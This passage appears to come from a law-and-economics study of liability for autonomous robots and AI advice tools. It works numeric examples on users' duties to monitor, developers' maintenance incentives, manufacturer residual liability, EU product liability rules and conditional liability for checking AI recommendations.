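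The defence would also stop users from choosing a worse precaution because it involves no human error. In Cooter and Porat's example, one precaution costs 100 and leaves 300 of expected harm, all from human lapses. Another costs 120 and leaves 350, none of it anyone's fault. The first is better for society, but an injurer liable for lapses would pay 400 for it and only 120 for the second. Cooter and Porat suggest that a city might replace a police officer with a traffic light for this reason, even if the officer would do the job better. A company might likewise replace a person watching its robots with an inferior automatic monitor.

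Excusing lapses, however, frees users from liability for the harm their lapses cause others, and so brings back the overuse that this liability had reduced. Cooter and Porat accept that the defence worsens overuse for dangerous activities such as driving, and think it is better suited to activities that benefit others, such as medicine. By that reasoning, there is a stronger case for excusing a nurse who misses an alarm than for excusing a company whose robots run among pedestrians.

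De Mot and Depoorter give another reason to be cautious about imposing many monitoring duties at once. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may check a dialysis machine every ten minutes, and then find it harder to remember to check another machine. A victim who sues over the first machine has no reason to consider this effect on the second. The drawbacks of a new duty to monitor therefore include the other things that people will forget because of it.

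### Errors that no user could catch

The law professor Andrew Selbst makes the most thorough case against relying on negligence here in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020). He is mainly concerned with tools that advise people, and with whether injured people receive compensation. Like the tumour-finding software, many of these tools find patterns that people cannot see, so their users often cannot tell a mistake from a discovery. Selbst argues that if it was reasonable to use the tool, a user cannot be negligent for missing an error that no human could have detected. The people injured by such errors will then usually go uncompensated, even if the tool reduces the total number of injuries.

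Excusing the user from a useless check is efficient, but the user then bears none of the harm, so overuse is at its worst. If checks on the warehouse robot were useless, its user would pay nothing while other people bore harm of 100 an hour. Selbst's concern about compensation therefore coincides with an economic argument for strict liability.

The decision to adopt a tool still seems relevant to negligence once someone is using it, though Selbst holds that it is not. Cooter and Porat note that a driver who swerves reasonably to avoid a child may still be liable for having neglected the brakes. Similarly, a hospital could be negligent for buying a diagnostic tool without testing it on its own patients, even if the doctor on duty could not have spotted the tool's error. The victim would still have to show that testing would have revealed the problem.

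Some hidden errors can also become visible. Selbst describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because these patients noticed symptoms early and received emergency treatment. Researchers found the problem because they had built the model so that people could inspect how it made its predictions. A doctor who saw that link and still followed the model could be negligent. But doctors can recognize such an error only when it conflicts with something they already know. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, they would have had no way to judge whether it was right.

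Selbst cites research at Duke's hospitals, where staff using a sepsis-detection tool gradually developed new expertise about it. Courts could use such knowledge to decide what a careful user should notice. Selbst doubts that this will happen quickly, because developers keep their test results secret, lessons from one setting may not apply in another, and the systems keep changing. He therefore wants legislation requiring interpretable and transparent systems, to make negligence more workable.

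A further objection is that users' attention is limited. Software that warns doctors about drug interactions often raises so many alarms that they start to ignore them, and it records every alarm they ignore. Selbst argues that if courts demand extraordinary vigilance from these doctors, fewer people will use the software, but if courts ask only what an ordinary doctor could manage, more victims will go uncompensated. He accepts Grady's pocket of strict liability as an exception, but fears that AI will make it the rule. People would then take the blame for failures they could not realistically prevent, a situation the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

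Making users pay for unavoidable lapses may be harsh, but it can be efficient because it discourages people from using systems that nobody can watch properly. It is harder to defend when the developer could have removed most of the false alarms at little cost. Before blaming the user, a court therefore has to decide whether the inattention was foreseeable misuse that better design would have prevented, and consider whether the warnings and marketing accurately described how much watching the system needed. A company that sold its robot as fully autonomous should not escape liability just because the user had a stop button. A user who understood the risk and ignored it has a much weaker case.

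Selbst also objects that AI tools can work better for some groups than for others. A diagnostic tool might save many lives, but mostly men's, and a doctor's duty of care to each patient does not include making sure that errors fall evenly across patients. The economist's sum of costs also leaves out how errors are distributed. More monitoring would not necessarily help, because a user who checks one case at a time may never notice that the tool fails one group more often.

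### The defence that the system acted alone

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025. According to the law firm Baker Botts, which describes the rule as narrow but targeted, it is now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code and has been in force since 1 January 2026.

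The act neither makes users strictly liable nor requires them to monitor anything. Californians already had a general duty of ordinary care, according to a legislative analysis of the bill (California Legislature, 2025). The act preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other parties. The warehouse company could not defend itself by saying that its robot chose to turn into the aisle, but it could still argue that six checks an hour were enough, that no check would have caught the error in time, or that the developer was partly to blame.

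## When user monitoring and developer maintenance both reduce risk

Developers often share the blame for an accident because most autonomous systems need both monitoring by the user and maintenance by the developer. The warehouse company can watch its robot, and the developer can repair faults in the software. When both efforts reduce the risk, the law has to give each party a reason to act.

Let x be the user's monitoring, at a cost c(x), and y the developer's maintenance, at a cost C(y). Society then bears

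c(x) + C(y) + q(x, y)h.

When the total cost of accidents and precautions is as low as possible, the user's monitoring and the developer's maintenance are each efficient given the level of the other. A court cannot work out the efficient level of one without considering the other, because well-maintained software leaves fewer errors for the user to catch.

Suppose a warehouse runs one robot for one shift a day over a year. An accident causes 1,000 in harm, monitoring costs 22, and maintenance costs 30.

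| Who acts | Accident risk | Cost of effort | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| User monitors | 6% | 22 | 60 | 82 |
| Developer maintains | 5% | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Both | 2% | 52 | 20 | 72 |

It is efficient for both the user and the developer to act. If the developer maintains the system, monitoring prevents 30 in harm instead of 40, which is still more than monitoring costs. If the user monitors the system, maintenance prevents 40 in harm instead of 50, which is still more than its cost of 30.

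### Why splitting the damages fails

Suppose a court makes the user and the developer each pay half the damages. If neither acts, each expects to pay 50. Monitoring would cost the user 22 but reduce the user's expected payment by only 20, to 30. Maintenance would cost the developer 30 but reduce the developer's expected payment by only 25, to 25. Neither acts, so the total expected cost is 100.

If one party acts first, the other still has too little incentive to act. Once the developer maintains the robot, monitoring saves the user only 15, and once the user monitors, maintenance saves the developer only 20. Yet both would gain if both acted, because the user would bear 32 and the developer 40, instead of 50 each.

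No other fixed split gets both to act. The user will monitor a well-maintained robot only if they bear more than 22/30 of the harm, or about 73%, and the developer will maintain a monitored robot only if it bears more than 30/40, or 75%, so the shares would have to add up to about 148%. If the user's share is between 40% and 55%, neither acts. A larger share makes the user monitor alone, and a smaller one makes the developer maintain alone, so the best total any split can achieve is 80.

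Joint and several liability does not solve this problem. If whoever pays the victim can recover half from the other party, each still bears half the damages. Even if neither can recover anything, a user and a developer who think the victim is equally likely to sue either of them will each expect to pay half.

A contract could solve this problem, since the two parties together would save 28 by acting. But each would need to know whether the other was honoring it, and users often cannot observe maintenance.

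### Charging both parties for the whole loss

Both parties have the right incentive if each loses 1,000 when an accident happens. The victim has lost only 1,000, so half of the 2,000 they pay must go to someone else. Langlais and Li (2023) arrive at an arrangement of this kind in a conference abstract, *Combining Tort and Product Liability laws in a world of Artificial Intelligence*. They find that when users have a duty to monitor, monitoring and maintenance are both efficient only if the victim pursues the user as the principal defendant, under joint and several liability, and the developer is strictly liable to the State. The size of the developer's fine depends on whether the user faces strict liability or negligence.

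The abstract gives no proof and no formula for the fine, so this example is a reconstruction from the warehouse figures, not the paper's own model. Suppose that after an accident the strictly liable user pays the victim 1,000 and cannot recover any of it, while the developer pays the State another 1,000. Monitoring a well-maintained robot then costs the user 22 and saves 30 in expected damages, and maintaining a monitored robot costs the developer 30 and saves 40 in expected fines, so both take precautions. If the user could recover half the damages from the developer, monitoring would save the user only 15, less than it costs, and the user would stop.

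The developer's fine may depend on the user's liability rule, because that rule determines who compensates the victim when the user was careful. Under strict liability, the user pays, so the developer owes the victim nothing and only the fine gives it a reason to maintain the robot. Under negligence, a careful user owes nothing. If the victim can then collect from the developer, those damages give the developer its full incentive, and the fine should be zero. If the victim cannot, the fine should be 1,000, as under strict liability.

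The claim that *only* this arrangement works must depend on the model's set of rules and its assumptions about what courts can observe. In the warehouse, a court that could observe both efforts could hold each party to a negligence standard. The user would then spend 22 on monitoring and the developer would spend 30 on maintaining the robot, each to avoid paying for accidents.

Charging two parties for one loss also has drawbacks. If the user is strictly liable, the user bears costs of 42 and the developer 50, for a total of 92, while society bears only 72. If the developer passes its costs on in the price, a warehouse that values the robot at 80 will not buy it, although society would gain 8 from the purchase. A subsidy of 20 per robot would correct this. The developer would also save 1,000 if the State did not learn of an accident, which might happen if the user and the victim settled privately.

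Shavell's *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) relies more heavily on payments to the State. Shavell considers roads on which most cars drive themselves, so driver fault hardly matters any more. In his model, ordinary strict liability for manufacturers would tend to leave accident risks about the same as with no liability at all.

For example, suppose two such cars collide and each side suffers 1,000 of harm. With no liability, each bears its own loss. If each must compensate the other, each pays 1,000 and receives 1,000, so each is still 1,000 worse off, although avoiding the crash would have saved the two sides 2,000 in total. If the payments go to the State instead, each side bears its own loss and also pays 1,000 for the other's, so each loses 2,000, the total harm from the crash.

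This reasoning does not apply directly to the warehouse, because a visiting driver hit by a robot has no robot of his own and does not need to be charged for the harm to the robot's owner. In the warehouse, a payment to the State is useful only because two parties control the same risk.

### Leaving the developer with the residual liability

If damages go to the State, the injured person gets nothing from a lawsuit and has little reason to bring one. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, raise this objection to Shavell's proposal and offer a rule without a fine, which they call manufacturer residual liability. A careless user pays for the accidents that result, a careless victim bears their own loss, and the developer pays if neither was careless, even if the robot had no defect and, for example, met a situation nobody had foreseen. If the user and the victim were both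 careless, a court can put the loss on either or divide it, and in the model this choice does not affect incentives.

The rule works in the warehouse example. A user who monitors pays 22 and owes no damages. A user who does not monitor expects to pay 50 if the developer maintains the robot and 100 if it does not, so the user monitors either way. The developer expects this and chooses maintenance, because 30 for maintenance plus 20 in damages is less than the 60 in damages for an unmaintained robot. The total cost is 72, and the victim receives full compensation.

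A rule that makes the user liable only for negligent monitoring, and the developer liable otherwise, can give each party its full incentive to reduce risk, unlike a fixed split of liability. The user monitors to avoid liability, and the developer then bears all the remaining harm.

When the developer bears the residual liability, it has a reason to maintain its robots even if buyers do not know how safe they are. In a competitive market, a developer that maintains its robots must charge 50 above the cost of making them, while one that does not must charge 60, so the safer robot is cheaper. If the user bore the residual liability instead, the developer would gain from maintenance only if buyers could see it and were willing to pay more for it.

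#### What courts must observe

A court applying the rule has to establish whether the user monitored enough, but not how much the developer spent on safety. Guerra and colleagues regard this as the rule's main advantage. Courts cannot directly tell which advances in technology would have been worth their cost, so they would struggle to find a developer negligent for not making them.

The court must still consider the robot's safety, because the user's standard of care depends on it. In the model, better technology makes human care less effective. If an update lowered the risk to 1% without monitoring and 0.5% with it, monitoring would reduce expected harm by 5 but cost 22, and a court should no longer require it. A court that kept the old standard would make users waste effort and let the developer escape liability for accidents that monitoring would rarely have prevented.

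The opposite rule makes the user pay for every accident unless the developer failed to maintain the robot. This also works in the example, because the developer spends 30 to avoid liability and the user monitors to reduce the remaining harm, which the user bears. Guerra and colleagues reject such a rule because a court would have to judge the developer's research. Their objection is strong where safety depends on inventing something better, but weaker for routine maintenance. A court can easily establish whether a developer released a patch for a known fault, and would find it much harder to establish whether a user was paying attention.

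Courts' mistakes about the user's conduct affect the user and the developer differently. Monitoring is still worthwhile for the user as long as courts catch more than 44% of careless users, since the user compares a cost of 22 with expected damages of 50. But when courts wrongly blame a careful user for an accident, the developer escapes liability. If this happens in more than a quarter of accidents, maintenance saves the developer less than its cost of 30.

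Real carelessness by users has the same effect as falsely blaming them. If more than a quarter of a developer's customers never monitor, the developer will not maintain its robots, because careless customers pay for their own accidents. The barge case suggests charging the careless user only for the harm that monitoring would have prevented and leaving the rest to the developer. If the robot is well maintained, the careless user then pays 30 of the expected harm and the developer pays 20. If it is not, the user pays 40 and the developer pays 60. Maintenance therefore saves the developer 40 whether or not the user monitors, and the user would still rather spend 22 on monitoring than pay 30.

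#### Who keeps the evidence

A victim who will receive compensation from either the user or the developer has little reason to prove that the user was careless, but the developer has a strong reason to do so. Guerra and colleagues expect developers to install black boxes in cars and decision logs in surgical robots, and think developers are better placed than victims to show what the user did. They conclude that careless users would be more likely to face liability than under ordinary negligence.

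But the developer wants evidence that the user was careless, not necessarily accurate evidence. It could record every alert the user dismissed and omit the hundreds of false alarms that came before. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) examines a similar problem, which he calls "algorithmic defensive design". A developer of medical AI can design both the recommendations and the record on which its later liability depends. Chan finds that whether negligence, strict liability or no liability is the best rule depends on what can be rewarded or punished using the record. This suggests that a regulator or the user should have some control over what a robot's log contains.

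When Guerra and colleagues wrote, no legal system used their rule, and they called their account of its effects "theoretical conjectures". Their model also assumes that courts know how careful everyone was, so it cannot show how well the rule would work with selective records.

### Users who cannot pay

Like strict liability, a negligence rule gives a user with very few assets little reason to monitor. Suppose a small firm runs the warehouse robot and can pay at most 200. Even if the developer does not maintain the robot, a careless firm faces only a 10% chance of paying 200, an expected cost of 20, so it will not spend 22 on monitoring. Under manufacturer residual liability, the developer owes nothing when the firm is careless, so the developer does not maintain the robot. The total cost rises to 100, and a victim who has lost 1,000 receives 200.

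The legal economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier proposed a remedy for such cases in 2005. As Guerra and colleagues describe it, the user of a dangerous product, such as a firearm, pays first, and the manufacturer pays whatever the user cannot. Hay and Spier called this "residual-manufacturer liability", but it differs from the later rule of Guerra and colleagues, which has almost the same name. The later rule makes the developer pay because the user was careful, not because the user lacks money.

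Hay and Spier's remedy does not make both parties act in the example. If a strictly liable user can pay 500 and the developer pays the other 500, neither acts. The outcome improves if buyers can see how well the developer maintains its robots. Maintenance would save the user and the developer 25 each, so the buyer would pay more for a maintained robot and the developer would recover the 30 it spends. But the user would still not monitor, because monitoring a maintained robot would save them only 15. The total cost would be 80.

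Guerra and colleagues write that the efficiency of their rule does not depend on the user's assets. This is true of accidents that happen despite the user's care, since the developer pays for those, but the user's decision to be careful does depend on its assets, as the firm with assets of 200 shows. Combining the two rules would help. If the developer had to pay the 800 that the careless firm could not, spending 30 on maintenance would save the developer 40, and the total cost would fall from 100 to 80. Requiring users to insure themselves could bring back monitoring as well, but only if the insurer could tell which users monitored and charged them less.

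The same problem arises when a developer goes bankrupt, because robots can outlast the company that made them. Guerra and colleagues suggest that courts could treat the use of an obsolete robot as negligence in itself. Where users do not know that their robot is obsolete, inspectors could check it periodically and withdraw its certificate. A developer still in business has a reason to retire old robots, since it pays for their accidents. It might offer free upgrades, set an expiry date, or lease robots instead of selling them.

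### How many robots, and how autonomous

Manufacturer residual liability leads to the same overuse as ordinary negligence, because a user who monitors pays nothing for the remaining accidents. Running the warehouse robot for a second shift would cost another 22 in monitoring and add 20 of expected harm. The user will run the shift if it is worth more than 22, although society gains only if it is worth more than 42.

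Guerra and colleagues propose that developers charge users according to how much they use the robot. A robot can record its hours, as a self-driving car can record its mileage, and a fee of 20 per shift would make the user bear the full 42. Competition should push developers towards such fees. The fees would not weaken a developer's incentive to maintain its robots, because a developer that neglected maintenance would have to charge 60 and would lose customers. Nobody can charge the victims, so people may still spend too much time near robots. Guerra and colleagues therefore call their result second-best.

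The second shift does not raise maintenance costs, because both shifts use the same software. Guerra and colleagues treat spending on safety, including later updates, as a durable precaution of this kind. In their formula, spending r divides the expected harm by r, so the developer should spend until the remaining expected harm equals r. Other things being equal, if people use the robots four times as much, the developer should spend twice as much.

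These results assume competition among developers. *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?* (Langlais and Li, 2024) considers a monopolist and drops the duty to monitor. In its model, courts can verify whether the robot was in human-driven or autonomous mode, so either the user or the developer is responsible for each accident, and both negligence and strict liability lead to efficient care and maintenance. The rules differ in how they affect the number of robots sold and the research that makes the autonomous mode suitable for more situations.

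Suppose careful human driving costs 20 and leaves 30 of expected harm, while maintenance in the autonomous mode costs 10 and leaves 10 of expected harm. Research that moves one situation from human to autonomous driving then reduces the total cost to society from 50 to 20, a saving of 30. The developer and user together may save more or less than this, because under a negligence rule a careful party does not pay for the harm that remains.

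| User's rule when driving | Developer's rule in autonomous mode | Saving for the two parties |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Negligence | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Strict liability | Strict liability | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Negligence | Negligence | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Negligence | Strict liability | 20 − 20 = 0 |

A monopolist can collect part of this saving through its price, so its incentive to make robots more autonomous is strongest in the top row. Some of that gain comes at the expense of victims, who receive no compensation when a well-maintained robot injures them.

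Research also depends on sales. Strict liability for users lowers what they will pay for a robot, and strict liability for the monopolist developer raises its costs. For a given amount of research, the developer therefore sells the fewest robots when both face strict liability and the most when both face negligence. Langlais and Li find that, when the two effects are combined, negligence for the developer always leads to more robots and more research than strict liability.

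The effect of moving users from negligence to strict liability depends on the size of the market. In a small market, the change reduces both sales and research. In a large market, it increases both, because a little more autonomy saves liability costs on many robots, and the improvement attracts buyers. In a medium-sized market, it can increase research while reducing sales.

Langlais and Li also compare two liability regimes. The first combines strict liability for users with negligence for the developer, and the second is the reverse, which they regard as the current law. The first is certain to produce more robots and more research than the second only if the autonomous mode is suitable often enough. With accident risks of 3% in human mode and 1% in autonomous mode, it must be suitable more than 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of the time. If the autonomous risk falls to 0.3%, the threshold rises to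 about 91%. Safer autonomous driving can therefore make the condition harder to meet, even as robots drive themselves more often.

In this model, the monopolist developer may do too much or too little research under any of the four combinations of liability rules. Langlais and Li find that it does the efficient amount when a regulator fixes the number of robots at the efficient level, the developer charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay, and both parties face strict liability. The developer then collects all the gains from its research and pays all the costs. The same arrangement leads to too much research if users face strict liability but the developer is liable only for negligence. A regulator and a court seem unlikely to coordinate so closely, and few developers know what each buyer would pay.

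The published version, *Which Liability Laws for Robots?* (Langlais and Li, 2025), keeps the two modes and the single responsible party in each. It concludes that the ranking of the rules depends on the size of the market and that extensive use of strict liability is never the best rule. This counts against imposing strict liability everywhere to encourage investment, but not against using it to induce monitoring, since nobody in the model monitors an autonomous robot. Langlais's page at EconomiX, the research centre in Nanterre, lists a paper with Li, "On the duty to monitor robots", as work in progress.

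### Updates under European law

The European Union has added maintenance to its product liability law. The new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) replaces the 1985 directive, and member states must transpose it into national law before 9 December 2026 (Association Henri Capitant, 2025). It covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, so courts will apply both for years.

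The directive treats software as a product, whether it is built into a robot or supplied separately. It also extends the developer's responsibility beyond the day of sale. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through someone else, and a court can judge the product's safety as of the moment that control ends.

Suppose a developer sells a warehouse robot in 2027, and in 2029 the robot fails to recognize a new kind of reflective vest. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect lies in software under the manufacturer's control, or in the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The developer might still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the fault with the knowledge available while it controlled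 the robot, although member states may exclude that defence.

The directive makes the developer liable for harm that results from a defect, including one that an update would have cured, but it does not require anyone to supply updates. The support and patching duties that Rachum Twaig proposes would go further, because a developer that neglected them would be presumed negligent. Developers might respond to the directive by selling robots that they cannot update, since they would then lose control of them at the time of sale. However, a robot with a known and incurable fault may count as defective from the beginning, which limits the appeal of this strategy.

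In the warehouse example, the directive combined with an ordinary negligence rule for users could lead to the efficient result. If courts treat a robot without the necessary updates as defective, the developer will spend 30 on maintenance to avoid paying 60. The user will spend 22 on monitoring to avoid liability under national law. But if the maintained robot is not defective, the victims bear the remaining 20 of expected harm, which the developer would pay under manufacturer residual liability.

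An update has no effect until someone installs it. If the developer writes the patch but the warehouse delays installing it to avoid stopping work, the developer has spent its 30 and the risk stays at 6% even with monitoring. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update whose installation was beyond its control, such as when the owner does not install a safety update the manufacturer supplied. The robot's developer could then use the defence that the defect arose after the sale.

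A user who ignores an update may be negligent under national law, and version records make an ignored update far easier to prove than inattention. The developer can avoid this dispute by installing updates remotely, but it then takes on the risk that an update itself causes an accident. If ignoring an update shifts the loss to the user, the developer might prefer to leave installation to the user. Courts therefore have reason to ask how clearly the developer explained the danger and how long the installation would have stopped the robot.

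However, if the robot was already defective when the developer sold it, the warehouse's failure to install the update does not reduce what the developer owes an injured visitor, although the developer may seek a contribution from the warehouse under national law. If the injured person is the owner who ignored the update, a court can reduce or refuse damages.

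## Letting users shift liability to the developer by checking

Under manufacturer residual liability, the developer pays when the user was careful. In a March 2026 paper, De Chiara and colleagues analyse a blunter rule for AI systems that give advice, which they call conditional liability. The user pays for any harm unless they checked the system's output, in which case the developer pays. Their model compares this form of a duty to monitor with two simpler rules, one under which the user always pays and one under which the developer always pays.

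### A doctor, a recommendation and a check

Suppose a doctor must choose between a safe, established drug and an operation. The operation is worth V = 4 to the doctor. It goes wrong in a share q = 30% of patients, causing H = 20 of harm to the patient and d = 4 of damage to the doctor's reputation. (Earlier, d was the chance that a check catches an error. This model calls that chance m.) Without further information, the doctor should prescribe the drug, because operating would bring 4 − 0.3 × (20 + 4) = −3.2 on average.

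The doctor can buy advice from an AI system with accuracy ρ. With probability ρ, the system works from sound information and is always right. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its recommendation is right half the time. A system with an accuracy of 50% therefore gives the right recommendation 75% of the time.

Everyone knows the baseline accuracy that existing technology provides. The developer moves first and can secretly spend money to raise that accuracy before setting a price. The doctor sees the price, guesses the accuracy and decides whether to buy. If the system recommends operating, the doctor can pay k = 0.2 to check the recommendation. A check detects a hallucination with probability m = 80% and never flags a sound recommendation as a hallucination. Finally, the doctor chooses between the operation and the drug.

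These values are illustrations from the paper, not estimates of any real market. At 50% accuracy, the system recommends operating on 600 of every 1,000 patients, and 75 of those operations would go wrong. If the doctor follows every recommendation, the total gain is 600 × 4 − 75 × 24 = 600. If the doctor checks all 600, the checks cost 120 and expose 200 hallucinations. The doctor then performs 400 operations, of which 15 go wrong, and the total gain rises to 1,120.

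Each exposed hallucination is worth only 3.2, not 24, because 70% of those patients would have done well anyway. Checking pays when the losses it avoids exceed its cost, or

m × (1 − ρ)/2 × [q(H + d) − V] > k × F,

where F is the share of patients for whom the system recommends operating. This is the simple checking condition again, with the error rate and the harm worked out from the doctor's decision. It holds here as long as accuracy is below about 89%. Below about 14%, even a recommendation that has passed a check is too unreliable to act on, and the doctor should ignore the system. Checking is therefore efficient when accuracy is between about 14% and 89%.

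### When one party always pays

If the user always pays, the doctor bears the whole loss of 24 when an operation goes wrong. The doctor's gains and losses from checking then match society's, so the doctor checks exactly when checking is efficient. The developer, however, spends nothing on accuracy, because it pays no damages and cannot charge more for an improvement that buyers cannot see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly observes that current law exposes the person who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error.

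If the developer always pays, it has a reason to invest, but the doctor loses only 4 in reputation when an operation fails. Operating is then worth 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 2.8 to the doctor even when the system is known to have hallucinated. If nobody can prove what a check found, the doctor gains nothing by checking, because the doctor would operate whatever the result. If someone can prove it, checking can only hurt the doctor, because finding a hallucination removes the doctor's protection from liability. The doctor therefore never checks, however inaccurate the system is.

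Splitting the damages in half fails here too, because the doctor still never checks and the developer has half as much reason to invest. Colorado nonetheless passed a law in 2026 that divides liability between developers and deployers by relative fault in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

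### What conditional liability changes

Under conditional liability, a doctor who checks avoids paying damages, so the doctor checks more readily. The result depends on what a court can establish. In the stronger version, the court can establish both that the doctor checked and what the check found, and a doctor who operates even though the check exposed a hallucination remains liable. In the weaker version, the court can establish only that the doctor checked.

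With a baseline accuracy of 50% and the paper's cost of investment, the outcomes per 1,000 patients are as follows.

| Rule | Final accuracy | What the doctor does | Failed operations | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User pays | 50% | Checks and acts on the result | 15 | 1,120 |
| Developer pays | 63% | Does not check | 55 | 987 |
| Conditional, result provable | 53% | Checks and acts on the result | 14 | 1,194 |
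| Conditional, only the check provable | 63% | Checks and ignores the result | 55 | 861 |

Conditional liability does best when the result of a check can be proved, because the doctor then checks properly and the developer still pays for the operations that go wrong despite the check. It does worst when only the act of checking can be proved, because the doctor then pays for 627 checks but operates on all of those patients anyway, and the developer is liable for the failures.

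#### Too much checking

Even the stronger version leads to more checking than is efficient. The doctor checks at any accuracy from zero to about 93%, although checking is efficient only from 14% to 89%. In the weaker version, the doctor checks up to about 95%.

Suppose accuracy is 90%. Checking the recommendations for 1,000 patients costs 136 and avoids 128 in losses, so society loses 8. But a doctor who does not check expects to pay 300 in damages. By checking, the doctor avoids those damages but spends 136 and loses another 112 from operations given up, for a net gain of 52. The waste is small because the check is cheap and the losses it avoids nearly cover its cost.

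At the other extreme, a system with zero accuracy makes random recommendations. A doctor who checks them would still gain 180, while the developer would pay 600 in damages. The developer would refuse to sell the system, since the doctor would pay at most 180 for it. In this example, the developer sells only if baseline accuracy is above about 9%, and at that level its investment raises accuracy enough to make checking efficient. Excessive checking at low baseline accuracy therefore disappears if the developer can withdraw from the market.

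*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues instead that users verify too little whenever liability is imperfect. Each user bears the full cost of verifying but gets only a little of the benefit, because verification also produces precedents, tools and safety knowledge that others can use. De Chiara and colleagues leave out these benefits to others. If each check in the example gave other people a benefit of just 0.07, all the checks between 89% and 93% would be worthwhile.

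#### Checking only to escape liability

In the weaker version, the doctor incurs a cost of 0.2 to check, and the check only shifts liability to the developer. This can be true even when the result of the check is provable, if the activity is safe enough that the doctor would go ahead regardless.

If the operation goes wrong in only 10% of patients, it is worthwhile even without advice, since 4 − 0.1 × 24 = 1.6. A system with an accuracy of 50% recommends operating on 700 of 1,000 patients, and 25 of those operations go wrong, causing 500 in damages. Checks cost 140 and prevent none of this harm, because the doctor operates whatever the result. They shift liability only for failures where the check found nothing wrong. A check that catches 80% of hallucinations therefore shifts 100 of the 500, which is less than it costs. A check that catches half shifts 250, so the doctor pays for it. De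 Chiara and colleagues point out that such wasteful checking becomes more likely as human checking gets worse.

For such low-risk activities, they find that making the developer pay is always better than making the user pay. The user makes the same decisions under both rules, and only the developer can improve the system.

### Why better technology can change the best rule

When a system is moderately accurate, a user's check prevents more harm than the developer's investment would. As the system improves, checks find fewer errors, but the developer's investment still reduces the remaining harm. The total gains per 1,000 patients show this change.

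| Baseline accuracy | User pays | Developer pays | Conditional, result provable | Conditional, only the check provable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 504 | 235 | 603 | 116 |
| 50% | 1,120 | 987 | 1,194 | 861 |
| 80% | 2,044 | 2,189 | 2,095 | 2,053 |

If the choice is between the two simple rules, the user should pay until baseline accuracy reaches about 65%, and the developer should pay after that. If conditional liability with provable results is also available, it is best up to about 71%. The changeover comes well before checking stops being efficient, so a legislature might have to give up some useful checks to get a more accurate system.

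Conditional liability also stops encouraging investment at very high accuracy. Once the doctor expects accuracy above 93%, checking is not worth the effort, even to avoid damages. The doctor stops checking and becomes liable again, and the developer stops investing because it no longer owes anything. Manufacturer residual liability avoids this problem if courts require only worthwhile checks. A doctor who reasonably skips a useless check would then owe nothing, and the developer would still pay damages.

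#### Better checkers, less accurate systems

A developer that pays for harm saves less by improving its system if users catch most of the errors. Under conditional liability with provable results, a developer starting from 50% accuracy raises it to 52.7% when checks catch 80% of hallucinations, but only to 51.3% when they catch 90%. Some reduction in accuracy is efficient, since errors matter less when someone catches them. But the efficient accuracy falls only from 63.7% to 63.0%, while the developer's investment halves. The developer ignores what accuracy is worth to the doctor, because the doctor cannot see how accurate the system is. Better checking still raises the total gain in this example, from 1,194 to 1,237.

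De Chiara and colleagues make the same point about a developer that always pays, but their proof relies on a case in which the developer's investment and damages together cost less when users do not check. Under the model's definitions, the total is always higher when users do not check. The conditional-liability example does not depend on that step of the proof.

#### Users with more reputation to lose

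A doctor who loses 20 in reputation instead of 4 has a reason to check even if the developer always pays. Lost reputation counts as a real loss in the model, so the increase also changes when checking is efficient. The efficient range is now about 25% to 96% accuracy, but this doctor checks between about 10% and 83%. Below about 25%, the doctor uses and checks a system that nobody should be using, because someone else pays for the patients' injuries. The doctor also stops checking too early, since checking remains efficient from about 83% to 96%.

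An improvement in baseline technology can then reduce the total gain. This doctor checks when the baseline is just below about 81.5% but stops once it is just above, because the doctor expects a better system. The developer has to invest heavily to limit its damages, and the total gain falls from about 2,061 to 2,025 per 1,000 patients.

A doctor may also refuse to use the system because the developer would be liable. The doctor foresees that, without liability, they will not check, and that a failure would still damage their reputation. If the doctor were liable, they would expect to check, and so would buy the system. With the example's other values, this can happen only if the expected loss of reputation exceeds the value of the operation by no more than about 5%, so it gives little reason to choose one rule over another.

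### The assumptions that matter most

Checking and investment conflict because buyers cannot see how accurate the system is. If they could see how much the developer had improved it, they would pay for the improvement, and making the user liable would produce both efficient checking and efficient investment. With a baseline accuracy of 50%, the developer would raise accuracy to about 64%, and the total gain would be 1,331, higher than under any rule in the table. Independent testing that buyers trusted would therefore weaken the case for making the developer liable.

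*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a different result in a model of an AI provider that sells to other firms. In the model, making the provider liable raises its fees but leaves investment and profits unchanged, because it passes the cost on. This is what one would expect if buyers already pay more for safer systems. Whether developer liability improves a system may therefore depend on how much its buyers can learn about it. A hospital that can run its own trials can probably learn more than a doctor with a subscription.

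The other main assumption is that users can prove they checked. If they cannot, conditional liability is no different from making the user pay. De Chiara and colleagues find that if both the check and its result can be proved, at least one of the two alternatives always does at least as well as making the user pay. Making the user pay can be the best rule only when checking is efficient, users have little reputation at stake and the result of the check cannot be proved. They add that these conditions may be common, and that litigation over who checked could be unreasonably expensive.

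The rule also depends on juries leaving the loss where the law puts it. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American mock jurors descriptions of harm involving generative AI and asked them to divide the fault. Of these, 36% assigned some of it to the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that a system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again. Some of the system's share moved to the user or the victim in between 27% and 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the system, depending on the calculation. A jury that did this could leave a user who had checked properly with part of the loss.

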